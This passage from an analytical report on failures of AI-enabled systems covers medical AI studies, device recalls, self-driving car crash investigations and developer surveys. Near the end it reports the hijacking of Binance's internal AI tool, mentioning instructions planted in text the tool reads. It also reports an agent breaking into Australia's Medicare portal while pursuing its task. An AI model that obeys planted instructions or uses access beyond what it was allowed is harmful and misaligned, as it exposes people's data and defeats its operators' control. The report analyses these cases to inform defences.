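A later study in Thailand's national programme, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, followed 7,651 patients between 2018 and 2020. The model was 94.7 percent accurate at detecting disease that threatened sight. About 32 percent of patients were referred to a specialist because of eye disease, poor vision or unreadable photographs. Specialists also checked every image as a safeguard. The study is good evidence that the model can read Thai patients' photographs accurately, but it had no randomly assigned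 comparison group, so it can't show how much sight the programme saved.

### Recalls after clearance

Recalls give some evidence about a device's problems after it goes on sale. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records and found 182 recalls affecting 60 of the devices (6.3 percent). Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of the recalls. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the FDA could not confirm the study's numbers.

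About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the figure for all devices cleared by the same route. This figure measures how early the recalls came, not how often AI devices are recalled. It is high partly because the field is new, since a device cleared in 2023 could not have had a recall in its third year by the time the study ended in November 2024. The researchers' survival analysis allows for this and still shows an early peak, with about 3.4 percent of devices recalled in their first year, compared with about 1.6 percent a year over the next two.

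Lee and colleagues also found that devices without reported clinical testing had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) examined 903 devices and found that manufacturers had recalled 7.8 percent of those without a clinical study and 2.6 percent of those with one.

Whether a device includes hardware may explain much of the link between clinical testing and fewer recalls. Ren and colleagues found recalls for 12.1 percent of products that combine software with hardware and 2.1 percent of those that are software alone. After adjusting for this and other features, they estimated that a typical device had a 4.9 percent chance of a recall within a year without a clinical study and a 3.7 percent chance with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped almost completely. Lee's analysis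 adjusted for the type of company, the medical specialty and the year of clearance, but not for hardware.

Hardware problems also make it harder to attribute recalls to the learned component. The 182 recalls in Lee's study include 14 for physical hazards and 13 for biochemical ones, which have little to do with machine learning. The study also did not count software updates that fixed faulty models unless the company labelled them recalls.

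Reports of problems with how people used a device were among the strongest warning signs of a recall in Ren's study. Of the 31 devices with such reports, 12 were recalled. Their estimated risk of recall was about three times that of other devices, though the data are compatible with anything from no increase to a tenfold one. This is consistent with the sepsis and eye-disease models, where the difficulties arose from the interaction between the model and the place that used it.

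### Reports about a surgical navigation system

The FDA also collects reports of injuries and malfunctions. Reuters examined these reports in *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (carried by Tuoi Tre News, 2026). The article's main example is the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. In 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that the system would use machine learning.

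The system had been on the market for about three years before that, and the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Afterwards the FDA received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. According to those reports, at least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the injuries allegedly involved the system showing surgeons the wrong position of their instruments. Two patients who had strokes are suing, and both claim that the AI contributed to their strokes. Acclarent denies the allegations.

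Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, replied that the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong. It said there was "no credible evidence" linking the system or its AI to any injury.

The reports cannot settle this because nobody has published the number of operations. The number of reports rose from fewer than three a year to about 25, but if surgeons used the system nine times as often after 2021, the rate per operation would be about the same. The FDA also warns that reports often lack detail, that several may describe one incident, and that reports alone can't establish blame.

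The failure may also lie outside the learned component. Acclarent said the new software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses. An error in the displayed position of an instrument could come from that software, from the tracking equipment, or from a poor match between the scan and the patient's head. Investigators would need the system's recorded data from each operation to identify the cause.

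Reuters also described at least 16 reports claiming that Medtronic heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. In its own review of all 16, Medtronic concluded that the device had missed one abnormal rhythm. It attributed some of the others to problems with how the data were displayed, but declined to explain every incident. If a display problem hides a correct result, the doctor is no better off than if the monitor had missed the event.

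Reuters counted at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 across all AI devices on the FDA's list. At least 115 of them mentioned software, algorithms or programming. The true number of failures could be higher or lower. When a doctor relies on a wrong measurement from a device, the error may look like the doctor's own, and then nobody has a reason to report the device.

### What clinicians do with a model's output

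According to Healthcare Brew, the American Medical Association advises that AI should not make decisions or operate without oversight by a health professional. Oversight protects patients only if the professional notices the model's errors and responds to its correct outputs.

Too many false alarms make it harder for staff to respond to the real ones. Wong and colleagues calculated that even with Epic's improved model, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis starting in the next 12 hours. If tired staff respond to a random half of the alerts, a model that catches 60 percent of cases leads to action in only 30 percent. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for eight hours, which reduces interruptions but doesn't make the remaining alerts more accurate. The researchers suggest having a nurse check the patient before the alert goes further.

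The opposite danger is that clinicians rely on the model too much. In MASAI, a radiologist who did so might look less carefully at a scan with a low score, and no second radiologist would read it. *Performance across different versions* suggests that this matters, because about 55 percent of interval cancers in its data had scored below 10. However, if over-reliance had been severe in MASAI, interval cancers should have risen, and the trial ruled out a rise of more than about 18 percent. This is an advantage of randomised trials, whose results include the effects of clinicians' bad habits as well as the model's errors.

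The risk from over-reliance also depends on what else the clinician can see. A radiologist can look at the same mammogram as the model and disagree with its reading, but a surgeon working deep in a patient's sinuses may have little besides the navigation screen to show how close an instrument is to an artery.

Clinicians may also lose skill if they always work with a model's help. MASAI's published results compare cancers, recalls and workload between two groups of women, but they don't show how well the same radiologists would read scans without the model after two years of using it. A hospital could find out by occasionally having its radiologists read old scans without the model, including some with known cancers. It would need to know this before relying on them to take over when the software fails.

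### From one clinic to the next

MASAI tested one version of one product in one region and compared it with reading by two radiologists. Where only one radiologist normally reads each scan, the model would save far less work, and its effect on detection could be larger or smaller. Its makers also keep changing it. *Performance across different versions* compared versions 1.7 and 2.1 of a mammography model that uses the same ten-point scale. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, against 87.1 percent for the older one, but did no better on interval cancers. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara, so a clinic that installs a newer version is partly assuming that the update did no harm.

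Epic's sepsis model has performed very differently from one hospital to another. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the first version gave AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined several of these tests and found an average AUC of 0.65. Epic told TechTarget that the review mostly covered first-generation models and that its current model can be adapted to each site.

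The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the first version did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several conditions. A hospital that resembles the test site in these respects has more reason to expect similar results, but it still needs to check.

A check takes longer when the condition is less common. To measure a sensitivity of about 60 percent to within 5 points, a hospital needs about 370 cases of sepsis (1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.05²). MetroHealth would collect these in about 11 weeks. A hospital with a tenth as many patients would need about two years.

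It is almost impossible for a single clinic to check whether a model misses more breast cancers. A clinic that screens 10,000 women would expect about 18 interval cancers with ordinary reading, and chance alone could move that number between 10 and 26, so a 20 percent increase would go unnoticed. The clinic can monitor more frequent events, such as how many women it recalls and how many scans receive the top score. A sudden change in either could reveal a faulty update or a new scanner whose images the model reads differently. The clinic would have to pool its records with those of many others to learn whether the model misses more cancers.

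## Investigations of accidents and breaches

Investigators start with a single failure and use recorded data, documents and interviews to trace it back through the system to where it began. Nobody can do this with a crash rate or a trial result. Pooled hospital records, for example, might show that a model misses more cancers than before, but not why it missed a particular one.

Investigators study only events that went wrong, so they can't tell how often the same conditions end harmlessly. Suppose that in nine out of ten investigated crashes of test cars, the operator was looking away from the road. That would suggest that looking away raises the risk of a crash if operators normally look away 10 percent of the time, but not if they normally do so 90 percent of the time.

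MITRE, the US non-profit that also runs the CVE catalogue of software flaws, publishes a database called ATLAS, which sorts attacks on AI systems by the attacker's goal and method. Its case studies include both real attacks and researchers' demonstrations. A separate public collection, the AI Incident Database, gathers reports of harm from AI in use, many of them from the press. Engineers can use either database to check whether the same thing could happen in their own systems. Counting the entries is much less useful, because an increase may reflect more failures or only more attention from journalists.

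### Uber's fatal crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's automated driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, reconstructed the crash from the car's recorded data. The table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

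| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's label for the woman | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane | None |
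| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Detects an emergency but holds back from braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and starts a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Operator turns the wheel |

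The car lost a little speed in the last 1.5 seconds only because it was approaching a planned right turn.

The sensors detected the woman early enough, when she was about 350 feet away, but the software combined successive readings poorly. It needed several positions to estimate where an object was heading. Each time it changed its label for the woman, it treated her as a new object and ignored her earlier positions. It then usually predicted that she would stay where she was.

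When a label lasted long enough for the software to estimate movement, its prediction also depended on how objects of that kind usually move. Vehicles and bicycles normally travel along their lane, so the software predicted that the woman would move along the lane next to the car's, not across the road. It had no usual path to apply to pedestrians away from a crossing, but it could still predict from a pedestrian's observed movement that they would cross. It could do this only while it kept labelling them as a pedestrian, and it never gave the woman that label.

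A more accurate classifier would have helped, but so would a tracker that kept the woman's earlier positions when her label changed. Uber's tracker discarded them, so a series of small labelling errors made it lose her path completely. In the stop-sign simulations by Wang and colleagues, the tracker compensated for the detector's misses because it kept a record of the sign.

### Why the car did not brake

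Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² (0.71 g), or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, it held off braking for one second while it checked whether the danger was real. The operator could take over during that second, but the system did not alert her to do so. Uber had added the delay because it was worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason.

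If the danger remained after one second, the car braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only when this would prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gently, even if braking hard would have made the impact less severe.

A rough calculation suggests that the one-second delay was only part of the problem. When the emergency began, the car was travelling at 19.3 metres per second and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. According to police measurements, the car could brake at 0.92 g (about 9 m/s²) on that road, so the distance it needed to stop was

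19.3² / (2 × 9) ≈ 21 metres

Immediate full braking might therefore have stopped the car just in time, though a low-speed impact was more likely because brakes take a moment to respond. But Uber limited how fast braking could build up, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach a deceleration of even 7 m/s². Within that limit, it would have hit her at more than 30 mph even without the delay.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was on. This was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system switched on, using 20 variations of the woman's movement and assuming perfect sensors. The car avoided her in 17 of the simulations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The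 NTSB concluded that in some respects Uber's system was worse at avoiding collisions than the one it replaced.

### The operator as a backup

Hard braking was ruled out and Volvo's system was switched off, so preventing the crash depended on the operator. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up again about one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react in time.

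Uber had made this lapse more likely. In autumn 2017 it reduced the number of operators per car from two to one. Supervisors rarely reviewed the videos from the cameras facing the operator, but between April 2017 and February 2018 they found 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones.

The NTSB cites research showing that people are bad at watching for rare failures, and become worse as the automation becomes more reliable. When a system relies on an operator to catch a component's failures, halving the failure rate doesn't make the system safer if the operator relaxes and misses twice as large a share of the failures.

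The case also illustrates selection bias in accident investigations. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. On an earlier lap, about 23 minutes before the crash, the operator looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same road, and nothing happened. Nobody would have investigated that lap, although the operator's behaviour was worse than it was just before the crash.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and the pedestrian's decision to cross there, possibly under the influence of drugs. Any of several changes could have prevented the death or made it less likely, so choosing one as "the cause" is partly a matter of convention. Engineers can learn more from the list of changes than from that choice. Afterwards Uber made the tracker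 keep an object's history when its label changed, allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, removed the braking delay and left Volvo's system on.

Uber then simulated the crash with newer software from September 2018, which recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. This is good evidence that Uber had fixed the faults investigators found, but the engineers knew exactly which situation the software would face, so the result is weak evidence about faults that had not yet caused a crash.

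### Cruise's crash in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal. The impact threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. That car hit her too, stopped briefly, and then drove on with her underneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise (2024) published two accounts together. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reviewed how the company had dealt with regulators, and the engineering firm Exponent analysed the car's behaviour, in a report with many passages blacked out. Exponent's timeline counts from the moment the Cruise car hit the woman:

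1. **2.9 seconds before.** The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph. The Cruise car was tracking both of them accurately, but its planning software did not consider that they might collide.
2. **0.8 seconds before.** She landed in the Cruise car's lane. By then the car was tracking her only intermittently.
3. **0.25 seconds before.** The car began to brake and steer because it detected something in the space ahead.
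4. **Impact.** The car hit her at 18.6 mph. Its software recorded a collision with the side of the car, although the front had hit her.
5. **1.8 seconds after.** The car stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then moved off to pull over.
6. **8.8 seconds after.** It came to a final stop, having dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

Exponent concluded that the Cruise car might not have been able to avoid hitting her. It would have had to start braking by the time she landed in its lane, and a human driver would probably not have reacted fast enough either. But an attentive human would have noticed the impact and stayed where they were.

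The car moved again because an error in tracking the woman's position led the collision detector to misclassify the impact. The detector located an impact from the object's last tracked position. Just before the impact, the car's laser scanners could detect only the woman's raised leg, so the tracked position was wrong and the detector registered a side collision. The car was programmed to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision, but to pull over into the outermost lane after this kind of side collision.

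The car was already in the outermost lane, so this instruction alone should have done no harm. But the car's map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not classify the car's position as a place to stop, and drove on to find another. If either the tracked position or the map had been right, the car would probably have stayed where it was.

A better classifier would not have prevented the car's second movement. The classifier had stopped recognising the woman, but this made no difference because, after a collision, the software treated every object as a person unless it was a vehicle or something similarly large. One of the car's cameras showed her legs the whole time, but the software did not use these images to stop the car. The car stopped because one wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which the software treated as a vehicle fault.

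### What a crash count would have missed

Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 because they might try to pull over after some collisions "instead of remaining stationary", according to NHTSA's summary of the recall filing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* names the collision detection subsystem as the component involved.

Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles, according to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*. Its cars had driven just over 5 million miles. If the estimate is right, the chance of at least one such collision over that distance was between 5 and 39 percent. Cruise could easily have driven that far without discovering the fault, and its crash rate would then have looked better.

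To show with 95 percent confidence that such collisions were rarer than the estimate, the company would have needed between 30 and 300 million miles without one. Because the fault was in software that every car ran, the investigation needed only one well-recorded crash to find a weakness in the whole fleet.

### Who investigates, and with whose data

Cruise and General Motors were Quinn Emanuel's clients, and Cruise hired Exponent. Exponent says it relied on Cruise's data and could not guarantee that they were complete. The legal scholar Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not mention General Motors' own.

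Of the two main technical findings, Exponent's explanation of why the car moved again deserves more trust, because it puts the fault in Cruise's own software and map, a conclusion a client is unlikely to have wanted. The finding that the first collision was probably unavoidable favours Cruise, and outsiders can't fully check it because parts of the supporting analysis are blacked out.

The NTSB had no client to please, but it too depended on data from the company it was investigating, Uber. However, it could compare Uber's record of the car's movements with data from Volvo's control modules, and the two agreed.

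Investigators can begin only if somebody tells them what happened. By the morning after the crash, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged the woman. Staff then met regulators and did not mention the dragging. They tried to show a full video, but poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permit, saying the company had not disclosed the car's second movement, in which it dragged her. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that staff had intended to mislead them. The firm interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, but no regulators.

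### Waymo and stopped school buses

American drivers normally have to stop when a school bus puts out its stop sign to let children on or off. Some of Waymo's cars drove past stopped buses, and in December 2025 the company issued a recall. For driverless cars, a recall usually means a software update.

Eleven months later, NHTSA was conducting a new inquiry into whether the update from the 2025 recall had worked (Chen, 2026, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*). The inquiry does not establish that the update failed, but NHTSA's concern fits a known difficulty with learned components. Engineers often can't change one behaviour in isolation and be sure that it has changed everywhere.

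Waymo's cars injure people much less often per mile than human drivers do, but that statistic doesn't count the times a car illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone. If children rarely step out from in front of a bus, a fleet could pass many buses illegally before its injury rate changed.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in California in November 2025. In April and May 2026, some of its cars in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area drove past signs for closed ramps and into construction zones. Waymo paused freeway trips in several cities in May. In June it recalled nearly 3,900 cars, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. According to the recall notice, the incidents happened because the software repeatedly failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones.

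The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's recall documents list eight incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Three cars entered a construction zone on Highway 101 near Burlingame. A day later, another car briefly drove onto the shoulder while trying to pass highway patrol vehicles that were forming a rolling roadblock to slow traffic.

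On 11 November California's DMV ordered Waymo's driverless cars off the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered construction zones where people were working. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the agency noted similar incidents on 18 May had already led to restrictions and corrective action. To return, Waymo must show that its cars detect and respond safely to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026).

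Waymo then issued two recalls on the same day in November, one for entering closed freeway lanes and the other for failing to stay stopped when police officers gave hand signals. Each covered 4,488 cars, apparently the entire fleet. The June recall covered fewer cars, probably because the fleet was smaller then. When Waymo filed the November recalls, it had already fixed the hand-signal problem with new software. It was still working on a fix for the closed-lane problem and was keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime.

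Waymo responded to the ban by saying that none of the incidents had caused a collision or an injury, and that it had chosen to restrict freeway driving in its other markets as well. The restriction is sensible because it removes the hazard completely while engineers look for a fix. The lack of collisions is less reassuring. Even if the eleven incidents were independent, it would rule out only a collision risk above about 24 percent per incident, with 95 percent confidence. A far smaller risk would still be unacceptable to people working in a closed lane.

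The incident rate also gives an idea of how much evidence it would take to show that a fix works. Eight incidents in 37 days is about one every four and a half days. If a new version changed nothing, Waymo would have about a 5 percent chance of going 14 days without an incident, so two weeks of normal service without one would suggest an improvement. Showing that incidents had become ten times rarer would take about 20 weeks without one. It would take longer if incidents tend to cluster, as the three on one day suggest.

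This evidence cannot accumulate while the cars stay off the freeway. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo plans to keep testing there with a trained specialist in each car. The company can count how often the specialist has to stop the car from entering a closed lane, but a few test cars will meet far fewer closures than a whole fleet.

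### The hijacked AI tool at Binance

Security investigations usually publish less technical detail than crash investigations, partly because the detail could help other attackers. In late October 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Futurism's account of Binance's own investigation describes months of preparation that included fake job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

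The AI tool was one of Binance's own. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argues that the tool was the only new element in the theft and that the other steps did not require AI. The attackers relied mostly on deceiving people, even though the theft was one of the largest of its kind. This supports the view that criminals use advanced methods only where they are easier than the alternatives.

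Attackers gain from hijacking a tool only if it can do or see something that they can't. The most reliable way to limit the damage is therefore to limit the tool's permissions, which helps however attackers take it over. Training the model might help if they plant instructions in text that the tool reads, as in EchoLeak. But if they steal an employee's login and use the tool as the employee would, the model could behave perfectly and still help them.

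### An agent in a Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of this only in September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI’s Medicare breach* (2026).

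The case is unusual because the intruder was the agent itself. Threat models normally assume human attackers, who give up when the effort exceeds the reward. An agent can try many ways into a system because they might help with its task, and each attempt takes it very little effort. Such an agent may therefore breach a portal that was safe only because nobody would bother to attack it.

OpenAI could reduce this risk by using ordinary software to block its agents from all but approved outside systems. The portal's operator could reduce it with the same precautions that stop human intruders. Both measures work even if the model misunderstands its instructions. The government did not hear about the breach for three months, which is a separate failure similar to Cruise's. An operator that does not know about a breach cannot investigate it or close the route the agent used.

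### Where each failure arose

The table sorts the cases by where the failure mainly arose. Most had more than one contributing factor, so some of the classifications are debatable.

| Case | Where the failure mainly arose | What went wrong there | Other factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe | Connection between components | The tracker dropped the woman's path whenever the classifier changed her label | Component: unstable labels. Human role: a distracted operator |
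| Cruise, San Francisco | Connection between components | The collision detector relied on a wrong position from the tracker | Component: a mislabelled map |
| Waymo, school buses | Update, if the inquiry confirms it | The 2025 recall may not have stopped cars from passing buses | Component: the original behaviour |
| Waymo, closed lanes | Component | The driving software did not recognise closures | Update: incidents continued after the June recall |
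| Waymo, police signals | Component | Cars did not stay stopped for officers' hand signals | – |
| Binance | Permissions | Attackers took over an internal AI tool | Human role: staff deceived by fake interviews |
| Medicare portal | Permissions | An agent was able to enter a system it had no right to use | Human role: late notice to the government |

The two failures that arose in a connection between components are also the two with detailed engineering reports, perhaps because such failures are hard to identify without that detail. A brief account of the Tempe crash would have mentioned a distracted operator and a car that failed to recognise a pedestrian, which would have put the case under human role or component. Investigators found the discarded tracking history only when they compared the car's labels and predictions at several points in each second. The description "failed to recognise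 construction zones" is equally brief. It could mean that the detector missed the cones, or that the planner received correct data about the cones and still chose a path between them.

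## What developers report: experience papers, interviews and surveys

Developers see many smaller failures besides the few serious ones that investigators reconstruct in detail. Some describe these smaller failures in papers, interviews and surveys, and their accounts are the most direct evidence on whether developers understand how learned components interact with the rest of a system.

Developers can reliably report that a system did something they didn't expect, and a single report is enough to show that a problem exists. But they can't report interactions they don't know about, so interviews miss some of the most important gaps in understanding. Interviews also don't show reliably how common a problem is, because researchers often recruit people they already know, employers can refuse to take part, and people with no interest in the subject tend not to answer.

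### Google's account of hidden technical debt

Technical debt is the extra work that a time-saving shortcut creates later. The programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the metaphor in 1992. Sculley, Davydov and colleagues (2014) applied it to learned components in *Machine Learning*, a workshop paper from Google. Sculley, Holt and colleagues gave a fuller account a year later in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*. They argue that developers can build a model quickly but that maintaining it is expensive, because many of the problems lie in the connections between parts rather than in any one piece of code. They suggest that machine learning may make up 5 percent or less of the code in a mature system.

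They call the first problem entanglement, and sum it up as "changing anything changes everything". Suppose a driverless car's detector reports distances 10 percent too short, and a braking model trained on those reports has learned to treat a reported 45 metres as 50. If an engineer then corrects the detector, it will correctly report an obstacle 45 metres away, but the braking model will still treat the distance as 50 metres and the car will brake late.

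Entanglement can also undermine redundancy. Suppose one detector misses 5 percent of pedestrians and another misses 10 percent, independently, so both miss the same person 0.5 percent of the time. Developers retrain the weaker one and cut its miss rate to 4 percent, but half of its remaining misses are people the other detector also misses. Both now miss the same person 2 percent of the time, four times as often as before.

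An undeclared consumer is a program that uses a model's output without the model's developers knowing. For example, a hospital's sepsis model might write its scores to a shared file, which another department uses to plan beds. If the sepsis team installs a version that scores patients on a different scale, the bed planning goes wrong and neither team knows why. Evtimov and colleagues encountered a similar dependency that was known, but it still delayed security fixes. Sculley and colleagues recommend restricting access to a model's output so that other teams have to ask for it.

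In a feedback loop, a model influences the data it later learns from. Suppose a breast-screening model sends half of all scans to two radiologists and the other half to one. Suppose also that two radiologists find 90 percent of cancers and one finds 75 percent. Even if both halves contain the same number of cancers, the records will show 20 percent more in the half read by two radiologists. Retraining the model on those records would reinforce its original choices. Loops can also run between systems that exchange no data. Sculley and colleagues give the example of two investment companies whose models affect each other through the stock market.

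The Google papers describe experience but do not measure how often these problems occur. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* acknowledges that technical debt has no strict measure, and that a team may still be working quickly only because the debt has not yet slowed it down. Its most dramatic example is the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because of obsolete experimental code rather than a learned component.

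More than a decade later, *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) still lists all three problems, now as risks to safety and security. This suggests that engineers still find the categories useful, but it doesn't show how many systems have these problems.

### Mismatched assumptions between teams

Data scientists usually build the model for a learned component, software engineers connect it to the rest of the product, and operators run it. Lewis, Bellomo and Ozkaya (2021), of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, studied what happens when these three groups make different assumptions in *Characterizing and Detecting Mismatch in Machine-Learning-Enabled Systems*. They interviewed 20 practitioners and identified 140 mismatches, in which they counted 232 pieces of information that one group had needed and another had not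 passed on.

| Subject of the missing information | Share of the 232 | Most common gap within the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 36% | Test cases, and specifications (17% each) |
| Operating environment | 16% | Logs, user feedback and other records from use (54%) |
| Task and purpose | 15% | Business goals (29%) |
| Raw data | 10% | How, when and where someone collected the data (48%) |
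| Development environment | 9% | Programming languages and tools (45%) |
| Data in operation | 8% | Statistics describing the data (37%) |
| Training data | 6% | How someone prepared it from the raw data (62%) |

Missing records of a model's use are especially serious for safety. One data scientist said that when a model made a bad prediction in service, the team could not reproduce it without the original input. The Tempe investigators could explain Uber's crash only because the car had recorded its own labels and predictions. Another interviewee moved a model from one programming language to another and traced a failure to differences in how the two handle decimal numbers. The program that actually runs can therefore differ from the model its designers tested.

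The study can't show that poor communication causes most failures. Lewis and colleagues counted a problem only if sharing information would have prevented it, so they left out cases where, for instance, nobody had enough data. All the interviewees were existing contacts, and most were data scientists.

A follow-up survey drew 31 replies, 15 of them from people who had already been interviewed. Only 5 of the 10 software engineers considered it important to know which version of the training data a model had used, compared with 12 of the 16 data scientists. These groups are too small to compare precisely. But if many engineers consider the version unimportant, that is worrying, because without it they may be unable to work out why a retrained model behaves differently.

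*Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (Nahar and Lewis, 2021) reports interviews with 45 practitioners at 28 organisations. Thirteen of the organisations built the model first and then designed a product around it. Model teams often said that their responsibility ended once they had delivered an accurate model. In several organisations, the product team had not planned to test the whole system, or tested it only informally. Some companies left system testing to a separate department that had no experience with machine learning. Only 11 of the 28 organisations collected any data on how their product performed in use.

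This study is probably the best interview evidence that developers don't fully understand these interactions. Even a skilled team can miss a bad interaction if nobody is responsible for looking for it. But the researchers deliberately recruited mostly outside the big technology companies, which tended to have clearer responsibilities and better monitoring, so the findings apply more to an ordinary company adding a model to its product than to Waymo.

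### Neglected data

In *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues at Google (2021) interviewed 53 practitioners in India, the United States and four African countries. Most worked on applications with serious consequences, such as cancer diagnosis, road safety and landslide detection. The researchers use the term "data cascade" for a chain of harmful effects that starts with a fault in the data and appears much later.

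Many of these faults arose when physical conditions affected the data from a sensor. A model for detecting traffic violations could fail after the weather moved a camera slightly. Eye-disease models trained on clean images failed on images that contained small specks of dust. Google's eye-screening model had similar trouble with poor photographs in Thai clinics. Cascades of this kind sometimes took two or three years to appear, far longer than testing before release normally lasts.

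Sambasivan and colleagues report that 92 percent of the practitioners had experienced at least one cascade. The share of projects with a cascade could be much lower. For example, if 40 percent of projects had one and each person had worked on five projects, then 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92 percent, of people would have experienced at least one. The sample was also not random, since the researchers recruited partly through personal contacts. The figure is good evidence that people in the field are familiar with such problems, but it can't be used to estimate the chance that a particular system has one.

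### What developers know about attacks

Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, describe a Microsoft study of 28 organisations. At each one, the researchers interviewed whoever was responsible for building models and whoever was responsible for security. Only five organisations said they had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. Of the 25 that gave a clear answer about their tools, 22 said they lacked the right ones to protect their models. (The paper's introduction puts this at 25 out of 28, perhaps because it includes the three that gave no clear answer.)

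Some of the security analysts wrongly assumed that popular machine learning libraries such as TensorFlow already protected models against adversarial inputs, because large companies had released them. Even if a library has no programming errors, a model trained with it can still misclassify an object that has a sticker on it.

Ten organisations said the attack that would harm them most was poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data. Two chose adversarial examples, and none chose physical ones such as altered road signs. The researchers suggest this is because none of the organisations made anything like cars or drones. The sample also left out start-ups and included many organisations in finance, healthcare and security, which probably know more about security than most.

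In *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (2021), Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues asked 15 practitioners from start-ups in Europe to draw their systems and mark where an attacker might strike. Two large multinational companies had refused to take part.

The participants often confused attacks on a model with ordinary break-ins. One, discussing adversarial inputs, said an attacker would need to know which keys the company used. Keys protect a server from intruders, but they don't help if the attacker can submit an input like any other user, as in the attack on Gmail. Thirteen participants mentioned an ordinary defence such as passwords or encryption. Eight mentioned something that makes a model harder to attack, often without realising it had this effect. For example, some had people check the data, but only to improve accuracy.

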